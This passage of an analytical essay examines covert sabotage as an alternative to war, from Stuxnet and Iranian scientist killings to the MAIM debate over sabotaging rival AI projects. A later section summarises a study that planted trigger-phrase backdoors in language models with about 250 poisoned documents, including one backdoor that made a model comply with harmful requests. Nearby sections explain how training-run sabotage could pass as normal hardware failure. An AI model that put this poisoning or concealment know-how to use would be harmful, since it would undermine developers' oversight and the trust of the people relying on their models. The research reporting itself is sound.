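The killings were different because nobody could hide them. Iran blamed Israel, and after Fakhrizadeh's death Iran's parliament passed the enrichment law over President Rouhani's objections. This is the kind of pressure from hawks that Carson thinks secrecy prevents. Iran still did not go to war, so the attacker's refusal to admit responsibility may be enough to let the victim avoid war, even if the victim publicly names the attacker.

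Most of Carson's cases also differ from sabotage in that they concern outsiders who secretly joined a war in another country. Sabotage takes place on the victim's own territory and often kills its citizens, so the victim's government is likely to find silence harder to defend at home.

### What cyberattacks can and cannot achieve

Lindsay argued in a 2013 article that Stuxnet supported the opposite of three expectations that many writers held after the attack: that cyber weapons would favor weak states, make attack easier than defense, and undermine deterrence because nobody would know whom to punish. Stuxnet took so much expertise, he argued, that it gave a small extra advantage to states that were already strong. He also argued that cyberattacks appealed most where deterrence was working, because an open attack there would bring a reply that the attacker did not want. The victim also has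 reasons to avoid a war in those conditions, so it may put up with a limited attack.

Lindsay and Lucas Kello debated the wider claim the following year in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Kello had argued that cyber weapons expand the range of harm states can do to each other between peace and war. Lindsay replied that the need for secrecy limits that harm. Stuxnet's makers had to keep the damage small because the attack would stop working once Iran found it. Cyber weapons are also poor tools for threats, since a state that describes its weapon tells the victim what to repair. He added that a surprise attack changes the balance of power only if the attacker follows it with force, and noted that attacking Pearl Harbor left Japan worse off in the end.

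Lindsay has since put less weight on Stuxnet as a separate event. According to the abstract of his later Hertie School talk, *Stuxnet revisited*, the worm influenced ideas about cyber warfare more than cyber warfare influenced Iran's enrichment. If Stuxnet was one part of a two-decade campaign, the useful question is whether the whole campaign, which included killings, replaced a war.

Thomas Rid, the scholar who doubted the story of the Soviet pipeline, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve a purpose and be political. In his view, no cyberattack had met all three conditions, and the known attacks were sabotage, espionage or subversion, which means undermining trust in a government or other authority. This doesn't contradict the Tallinn lawyers, because an attack can be an illegal use of force without being war. Rid's conditions may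 also explain why killings are riskier than malware. Killings are lethal and political, and only their small number and the attackers' denials keep them from looking like war.

Lennart Maschmeyer argues that the damage tends to be small because attackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another (summarized in Aanonsen 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). More of one usually means less of the others, so most cyber operations are "too slow, too low in intensity, or too unreliable" to achieve much. Maschmeyer later added secrecy as a fourth trade-off. Stuxnet illustrates the problem. Its early version was slow and tightly controlled, while the 2009 version spread by itself, which led to its discovery.

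Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, accepts that these trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer underrates what cyberattacks could do. One operation can hit many systems at once, and the effects of repeated attacks can add up. He also argues that states had held back because little was at stake for them, and that they might take greater risks in a war. He wrote this in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. As the invasion began, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off thousands of internet users across Europe and disrupted part of the Ukrainian army's communications. Because that attack supported an open war, the attackers did not need to limit the damage to avoid starting one.

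### The case for sabotage as a substitute

*In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) makes the clearest case that covert attack can take the place of war. James Lewis, a Washington analyst of technology policy, calls covert action a middle ground between acquiescence and open war. He compares the Stuxnet worm with sabotage teams, air strikes, missiles and even occupation, all of which risked more deaths among the attackers and more escalation. Stuxnet produced no pictures of smoking buildings and no captured pilot. Lewis regrets only that the worm was discovered too soon.

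He also denies that Stuxnet made attacks on the United States or its allies more likely. He argues that other states already had such weapons and held back from physical destruction because they feared a violent American response. Iran's attacks on Saudi Aramco and the American banks don't contradict this claim, because they wiped data and blocked websites without damaging machinery. But he allows that states such as Iran might accept more risk, and in 2020 Iran attacked Israeli water systems in a way that could have poisoned people with chlorine, according to Aanonsen. Israel responded by disrupting the computers of an Iranian port, and neither side went further at the time.

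The Bush administration feared that Israel would bomb Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and Bush reportedly asked his staff for a third option besides supporting an Israeli attack or relying on diplomacy alone. If that account is right, Stuxnet was partly meant to keep Israel from starting a war. An operation can do this even if it has little effect on the centrifuges, as long as it persuades the ally to wait. Israel did wait, though American opposition to a raid may explain that better than Stuxnet does.

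Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that a cyberattack can release pressure in a crisis, because a leader can respond without bombing anyone. The best example comes from June 2019, after Iran had shot down an American drone. President Trump decided against a conventional strike, and on the same day US Cyber Command attacked Iranian intelligence and missile control systems. But Cyber Command had been preparing the operation for weeks, so it might have gone ahead anyway. Any release of pressure also lasted only a few months, since Trump ordered the killing of General Soleimani six months later.

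Aanonsen objects to the way scholars have built such theories. She argues that scholars and officials have partly created the usefulness of cyber weapons by discussing Stuxnet as a success, and that their ideas then influence policy. All the theories are weaker as evidence for a similar reason. Scholars took the idea of substitution from a few incidents, mostly between Iran, Israel and the United States, and then used the same incidents to support it.

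### What people choose in experiments and games

Researchers can get around the shortage of cases by inventing crises and changing one feature at a time. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American adults and varied whether the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, even when the damage was comparable. This supports Rid and Lewis but fits poorly with the Tallinn lawyers' approach of judging an attack only by its effects.

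Officials seem to behave similarly. Schneider also reviewed war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, with military and government experts playing national leaders. The players mostly avoided cyberattacks before conventional fighting began because they feared escalating the crisis. But when the other side attacked their computers, they generally did not respond with force. They overestimated how dangerous their own cyberattacks would seem, at least to players like themselves.

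Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano reached a compatible result in *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), which combined surveys with simulated crises. Only some participants had cyber responses available, and those who did tended to use them in place of stronger measures, as the idea of pressure release predicts.

A later game gives more reason for concern. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players, in teams, manage a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable. The greater danger came from confidence in the secret advantage, which encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces openly. Fear that their own system was vulnerable did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons.

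None of these studies shows how a real government would respond to Stuxnet or to a murdered scientist. Survey respondents answer within minutes and bear no consequences. Students may lack officials' experience. Officials in a game know that nobody will die and that the game will soon end, so they may be bolder or more careful than they would be in office. Most of the players were American, so the results are weak evidence of how Iran's leaders think. The scenarios usually make clear that an attack has happened, and often who did it, while a real victim of sabotage may spend months blaming its own engineers. The games are much better for comparing groups whose scenarios differed in one detail than for estimating how often real crises would escalate.

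### When a deniable attack replaces a war

Carson's theory suggests that a deniable attack can replace a war as long as both governments can avoid acknowledging it. However, exposure alone has not been enough to start a war. When American officials described the Stuxnet operation to a reporter in 2012, Iran's hackers stepped up their attacks on banks, but neither country bombed the other. Secrecy seems to affect how a country retaliates more than whether war follows.

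Deaths have a similar effect. The Tallinn lawyers' test covers both killing people and breaking machines, but killing is more serious under Rid's definition and in ordinary politics. Iran still did not respond to the killings of 2007 to 2020 with open war, though they probably led it to attack Israelis abroad. Repeated attacks may together count as an armed attack in law and, as Healey argues, have a larger strategic effect. But Iran's enemies attacked it for nearly two decades before the open exchanges of 2024, so repetition cannot explain the timing.

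Lindsay's condition fits the record better. For most of those years, Israel and the United States had to expect that an open attack would bring missiles from Iran and Hezbollah. By 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses, so it had much less to fear. It then attacked openly, bringing the killing of scientists "out of the shadows", in the words of Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. If cyberattacks and other covert tools are most attractive when deterrence holds, they should lose much of their appeal when it fails.

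Two older cases support the same conclusion. The CIA sent doctored goods to the Soviet Union, which could have destroyed American cities, and neither side considered open war over it. Iraq in 1981 was already fighting Iran and could do little to Israel, which bombed Iraq's reactor about two years after the explosion at La Seyne. If Israel was behind the explosion, as the French suspected, the sabotage delayed an open attack only briefly.

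Covert access can make a later war easier to start, as Israel's files on Iran's nuclear scientists did in June 2025. Israel's attack that month also fits Lindsay's point about Pearl Harbor, because Israel followed the surprise with days of bombing, whereas nobody followed Stuxnet with force.

If Maschmeyer is right that hidden attacks usually do limited damage, a covert campaign leaves the threat largely in place. The attacker will then reconsider an open attack each time the rival's ability to retaliate weakens. A settlement could end that cycle, as the 2015 agreement did for a few years, or the rival could give up its program.

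## The argument over sabotaging rival AI projects

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep rival states from racing to build a dominant AI system. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in reply.

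Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. Developers produce the leading AI models in training runs, long computations that use thousands of specialized chips in large data centers.

### Why each side would hold back

The argument for sabotage starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disarm other states' nuclear forces. Russia would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become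 permanent. The developers might also lose control of the process, which would threaten their allies as much as their enemies.

The next premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The evidence includes data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. Any developer that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if governments understand both the danger and the vulnerability, each must expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so none will make one.

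*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists the actions a state could take against a rival's AI project in order of escalation. The first is spying to learn what the rival is building, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favors halting advanced AI development, gives two reasons for escalating slowly. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether the milder measures are enough.

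Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds covert measures like those used against Iran. China might hire criminals inside the United States to cut a data center's cables or damage its grid connection, or it might assassinate leading researchers. One defender of MAIM argues that stealing a finished model also belongs on the escalation ladder, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

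The paper did not make clear whether its three authors were predicting this standoff or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made this complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an April 2025 post on Peter Wildeford's blog. Delaney's later review separates the two claims. The prediction is that no state will build superintelligence alone, because other states will threaten or attack any that tries. The recommendation is that the United States and China should develop AI slowly and together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Hendrycks and Khoja defend both, and want governments to discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack and to let each other verify what their data centers are doing.

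### What a rival could see

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when the rival is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could reliably tell. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can make up for having fewer of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress would also be good enough to copy it, so the rival would have reason to treat the spying as part of the race.

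Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage a harmless project, or might miss a new design and do nothing. A state that expects its rival to attack on suspicion has a reason to attack first and to spread false information that makes its own program look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but say the race for superintelligence creates them, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that the race would cause suspicion anyway. But a false alarm does more harm if a government has already prepared the sabotage and decided that it would be justified. American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether Iran had a weapons program even when inspectors were there, and no international inspectors visit AI laboratories.

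One possible trigger for an attack, suggested by Hendrycks, is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this leaves almost no margin for error, since some people think the step from there to dominance could be very quick. He also thinks no particular day would mark the shift to automated research. AI tools speed up researchers a little more each year, and a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less.

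Abecassis finds circular reasoning here too. The threat of sabotage is meant to make rivals accept inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish work it cannot see, and without inspections it may not see that work.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney similarly says that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still careful.

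Neither example quite fits, because with AI the act itself is hard to see. In both examples the response is uncertain but the act would be obvious, since a country notices when its power fails or a foreign jet enters its airspace. The power grid example also relies on retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published the first detailed critique a week after the paper appeared. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state would lose about as much by halting its program as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state has little to lose by continuing the program.

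This objection depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose a state loses its investment if sabotage succeeds, gains ten times that amount if sabotage fails, and gains nothing by holding back. Racing is then worthwhile on average unless sabotage succeeds at least ten times out of eleven. If the prize is worth a hundred times the investment, sabotage has to succeed about 99% of the time, far more often than covert sabotage ever has.

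An attacker could change this calculation by threatening other damage as well. If a failed bid brought the state total losses of ten times its investment, an even chance of failure would cancel the expected gain. Abecassis makes the same point using deterrence theory, which distinguishes denial (convincing a rival that it will fail) from punishment (making it suffer even if it succeeds). He thinks sabotage can probably only delay an AI project, which is too weak a form of denial when the prize is world dominance. The threat would then have to include punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

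In game theory, two sides are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual nuclear restraint is one, because whoever attacks first gets destroyed. Mutual restraint over AI may not be, if the prize for racing is large enough to outweigh the risk of sabotage. But an unlimited prize would justify any gamble, including nuclear war, and real governments are more cautious than that. Abecassis himself allows that leaders who dislike risk might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the average payoff favored going ahead.

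He also reports on two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programs continued, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development in any game. He notes that the sample is small. People who know they are playing a game may also sabotage more freely than governments would.

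Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, attacks would show that others were serious, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one. Iran's enemies also used sabotage to slow a determined rival, but they still ended up bombing it.

Delaney is one of the few people in the debate to give numbers. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to cripple it at about 70%. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay the American program by at least six months, and if those attacks happen, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The multiplication is sound as long as each figure assumes the earlier steps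 have happened, but the figures are guesses. His method also leaves out deterrence in the strict sense, where fear of sabotage leads the United States to hold back at the start and China has no need to attack.

### From nuclear deterrence to the bombing of Iran

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and say that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. For example, everyone recognizes a nuclear launch and usually knows who is responsible, and the victim can be confident that its own missiles will survive and reach their targets. A nuclear missile also can't decide to launch itself, while advanced AI might escape its developers' control. The list builds partly on the RAND commentary.

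Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the comparison too literally. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state applying MAIM would act before its rival finished the project. They compare this to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

The Iranian comparison is better, but it gives their case little support. By late 2010 Iran knew it was under attack and had a good idea by whom, and it kept enriching uranium. Supporters of MAIM can fairly object that nobody gave Iran a clear condition, such as a promise to end the attacks if it stopped at a certain level, so its behavior is a poor test of a threat tied to one act. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could bomb its nuclear sites. It had already done so when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, and it did so again within six months.

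Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to end a rival's program. But they don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if it became evident that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

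Wildeford and Delaney raise a related doubt about the milder steps, which is that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. The 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that a bid for total dominance through AI could count as an act of war. That would be a large change in the law, since training a model does not injure anyone or damage anything.

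### A threat that works best when nobody suspects it

Covert sabotage is harder to use as a deterrent than nuclear missiles, which a state can display because the enemy still can't stop them. Sabotage depends on surprise, so a state that reveals how it would corrupt a rival's training run shows the rival what to repair, as Lindsay argued about cyber weapons in general. But the threat must be known to some degree, because a rival that suspects nothing has no reason to hold back.

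Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out. This is right if the aim is only to make a government doubt that its project will succeed, since the government has to believe that somebody can get in but doesn't need to know who or how. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could no longer trust its own models with military tasks. The claim would reveal no methods, but a state with no access could make the same claim, so the United States would have to decide how much to believe it.

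It is harder to make a rival stop one particular activity without revealing anything. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival could learn from early attacks alone that it had crossed a line. The rival would have to recognize the trouble as an attack, connect it with the right activity, and believe that the attacks would end if it stopped. Fast16, the bomb-simulation malware, could hardly have served as such a warning, because its makers wanted the engineers to blame their software or themselves. Stuxnet's makers could not have offered to end the attack without admitting that it was theirs.

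After sabotaging a rival's project, an attacker could admit it privately through diplomats and explain why. It would probably lose the access it had used, and it might give its rival proof of an illegal act. It could limit the loss by keeping several ways in and revealing only one, or by disclosing an old operation that no longer mattered. Either would demonstrate skill, but the rival would still have to guess whether the attacker could do it again, and it would immediately start looking for other intrusions.

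A country may guess who sabotaged it without an admission, as Iran did when it blamed Israel. Countries other than the United States and China might also sabotage AI projects. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it has no other way to compete. If Russia secretly damaged an American project while Washington and Beijing were keeping an agreement to slow down, the Americans might well conclude that China was cheating.

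Sabotage can also be dangerous when it stays hidden. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so that both sides expected to win. Similarly, in the war game on hacking nuclear command systems, a secret advantage made teams bolder.

Even a threat that rivals believe will also weaken over time, because they will defend against it. Hendrycks and Khoja count this partly as a benefit, since money spent on security is not spent on research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some merit in MAIM but are more worried. They expect AI-assisted monitoring to make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

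MAIM's defenders therefore ask states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, the level meant to keep out the most capable states. This would be a strange policy to defend in Congress, and hard to limit to one rival, because a company open to Chinese intelligence is also open to other governments and probably to some criminals.

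### Making an attack less worthwhile

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed ways to keep the peace without threatening to attack AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on resilience. They want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without disrupting its own progress, much as forces that could survive a first strike stabilized the nuclear rivalry. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, a step short of superintelligence.

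Resilience can work even when it is public, because a rival that believes a government has spare capacity and well-protected weapons has less to gain from attacking. But resilience may not reassure a state that expects superintelligence to overcome any defense, and it does nothing to slow a developer that is about to lose control of its own system. Supporters of MAIM care about both cases, so they would still see a use for sabotage even if it deterred nobody.

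## What experiments and incidents show about sabotaging AI development

No public evidence shows that any government has sabotaged another country's AI program, so the threat behind MAIM has no track record. But experiments and a few recent incidents give some idea of what such sabotage could achieve. A saboteur could attack the chips, the training run, the buildings or the people. States have attacked all of these, or their equivalents, in nuclear programs, but the attacks that worked depended on conditions that an AI project may not share.

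### Chips

Doctored parts reached Soviet factories and Iran's plants because the buyers were acting in secret and could not question the maker. Chinese AI companies can buy permitted American chips openly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells them in very large numbers worldwide, and a deliberate flaw would threaten its whole business if one customer found it. A government could tamper with a single shipment without telling the company, but a large AI project uses many thousands of chips, and engineers would soon notice that one batch behaved differently. Banned chips smuggled into China are closer to the earlier cases, because their buyers have as little recourse as Khan's customers did.

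Suspicion of sabotage has already affected the chip trade. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, and mentions American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. The suspicion therefore came at least partly from a public proposal in Washington. Nobody has published evidence of a flaw in the H20 itself.

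Daily Sabah's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia’s H20 chips* noted that the summons cast doubt on Nvidia's sales in China, which the US government had allowed to resume only weeks earlier. Later that summer, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip and Nvidia asked suppliers to stop work on it. It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of sabotage, because China also wants its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and a security scare is a convenient way to encourage that.

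Gus Weiss expected that exposing his doctored goods would turn the Soviets against Western technology. The H20 affair suggests that a rival may turn away from foreign technology even if nobody has tampered with it. Sabotage would then add little except the risk of getting caught. Suspicion also gives China a reason to make its own chips, which would put them out of an American saboteur's reach. The United States can also keep chips from China without sabotage by banning their sale, as it had done with the H20 until that July.

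### Poisoned training data

A language model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it. Unlike the bomb designers whom fast16 targeted, its developers can test the finished product as often as they like, but a test reveals only the faults it triggers. A saboteur could plant a backdoor, a fault that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears in the model's input. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the text the model learns from.

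*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment of this kind. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

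The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Larger models received proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into each data set. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They then compared each model's output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the writing had visibly broken down.

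With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text that the 13-billion-parameter model read. Poisoning 0.1% of that text, a share used in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Smaller experiments with other effects gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in another, it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the second experiment, the outcome still depended on the number of poisoned examples when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

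These results matter more for the security of AI models than for delaying a rival. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and the one that complied with harmful requests did about as well on standard tests as a clean model. A developer who trained such a model would lose time only if it found the backdoor. To slow a rival directly, a saboteur would have to make the whole model worse, which Souly and colleagues did not try to do. A few hundred poisoned documents probably could not do that, because more than 99.999% of the training text would still be normal.

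Discovering a backdoor could delay a developer, which would have to search its data and perhaps retrain the model without being sure it had found everything. An army that relied on the model might stop using it in the meantime, which is the effect Delaney has in mind in his Chinese example.

The backdoors also might not last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was also far smaller than those of the leading companies, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a model of any size is an extrapolation.

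Getting poisoned text into training data seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study that estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. Targeting a particular company is harder. Stuxnet stayed inactive until it reached the right controllers, but a poisoned web page may end up in the training data of any company that collects it, including companies in the attacker's own country. Contractors who write examples for the later stages of training would be a more precise route, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied its practicality much less.

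### Sabotage that looks like ordinary failure

Stuxnet's makers could hide their damage because Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. The chips in a large training run also fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, almost eight a day. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

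This helps a saboteur hide, but causing interruptions would not delay training much. Developers save copies of the half-trained model at intervals, so after an interruption they lose only the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. Meta still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training, so interruptions took up at most about five days. A saboteur who doubled the number of interruptions would have delayed Meta by up to another five days, and the engineers would almost certainly have noticed.

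A saboteur who wanted to go unnoticed would have to do much less. If failures came at random, the number in such a period would typically vary by about 20 either way. Twenty extra interruptions would look like bad luck and would have delayed Meta by about six hours. Real failures come in clusters because one bad batch of parts can cause many, so a careful saboteur might get away with somewhat more. But they don't seem able to cause a delay of weeks with this method alone. A broken centrifuge was a more lasting loss because Iran was short of the steel to replace it.

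Silent errors would be a more serious problem. A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting any fault. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to such errors, and nobody knows how many more went unnoticed. A saboteur who could imitate them would corrupt a training run the way fast16 corrupted a bomb simulation, and the developer might blame its own design for a disappointing model.

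Developers have a defense that the bomb designers seem to have lacked. They usually train small versions of a model first and use the results to predict the large one's performance. If the large run falls well short of the prediction, they will see it early, although they may not know why. A shortfall of a few percent would be much harder to distinguish from a poor prediction.

### Data centers in the 2026 war

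The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar hit programs that depended on one main site. The most important attacks on data centers so far hit Amazon Web Services, one of the world's largest cloud computing companies, which has sites in many countries. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign, Iranian drones damaged three of its data centers. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

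Amazon divides its sites in a region into zones, so that a failure in one should not affect the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Iranian drone strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, and that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

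These were open attacks during a war, so they don't show what a deniable attack might achieve. There is no sign that they interrupted the training of any AI model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses Amazon's service to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Iran may have wanted to hinder American AI, but most of the known harm fell on people trying to pay for things or order food.

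The strikes showed that a much weaker state can knock out a large data center within its drones' range, and that spreading work over several nearby buildings is not enough protection when an attacker can hit more than one. But training interrupted by a power cut can generally restart from the last saved copy of the model, whereas the 2021 power cut at Natanz broke centrifuges because they were spinning at the time. The saved copy can also be stored in another country, where it would survive the destruction of the data center.

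Destroying the building would still take away the computing power the developer needs for its next model. Replacing thousands of chips and the electrical equipment around them could take months, far longer than the delay from poisoned data or extra interruptions. A developer with spare capacity elsewhere would lose less. Physical damage is therefore probably the best way to slow an AI project substantially, but it is the hardest to deny. An attacker might pass off one fire or explosion as an accident, as Iran's enemies may have hoped to do at Natanz in July 2020, but could hardly do so with a series of them.

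### Killing AI researchers

AI companies depend on unwritten skills, as the Manhattan Project did in Wellerstein's account, and losing a few senior people might well set one company back. But several companies in the United States and China have built strong models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Killing the staff of one American company would therefore probably not delay the United States for long.

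Job offers may work better than killings, as they probably did with the German rocket engineers working in Egypt. AI companies already hire away one another's researchers, legally and often. A government could weaken a foreign laboratory by offering its best people jobs and visas. Their departure would harm the laboratory as much as their deaths would, and it would also benefit the government's own program.

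Individual researchers may also be becoming less important. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI likewise says that people set its research priorities. If the trend continues, killing an ordinary researcher will achieve less and destroying chips will achieve more, because AI systems need chips to do research. But the few people who choose the direction of the work may matter more than before, since each would direct much more of it.

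Iranian media have claimed that such a killing has already happened. Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher, died of a knife wound in Nice, France, on 28 March 2026. Imaz Press' *Nice : un adolescent en garde à vue après un meurtre* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's account of what is evidently the same case, without naming the victim. Someone cut a 33-year-old man's throat in the shared part of his apartment building, and police detained a 15-year-old boy with a record of violence linked to behavioral problems. The boy is now in custody under formal investigation for murder, according to i24NEWS's *Chercheur iranien assassiné à Nice*. French authorities have not offered a motive.

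Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (15 June 2026) presented the death as part of a decades-long Israeli campaign against Iranian science. Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, relays the channel's claims that all the evidence pointed to the Mossad and that French prosecutors had identified no suspect. The second claim is wrong, because the prosecutor had announced a boy's arrest the day after the killing. In May, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman had instead linked the case to two other killings of Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism.

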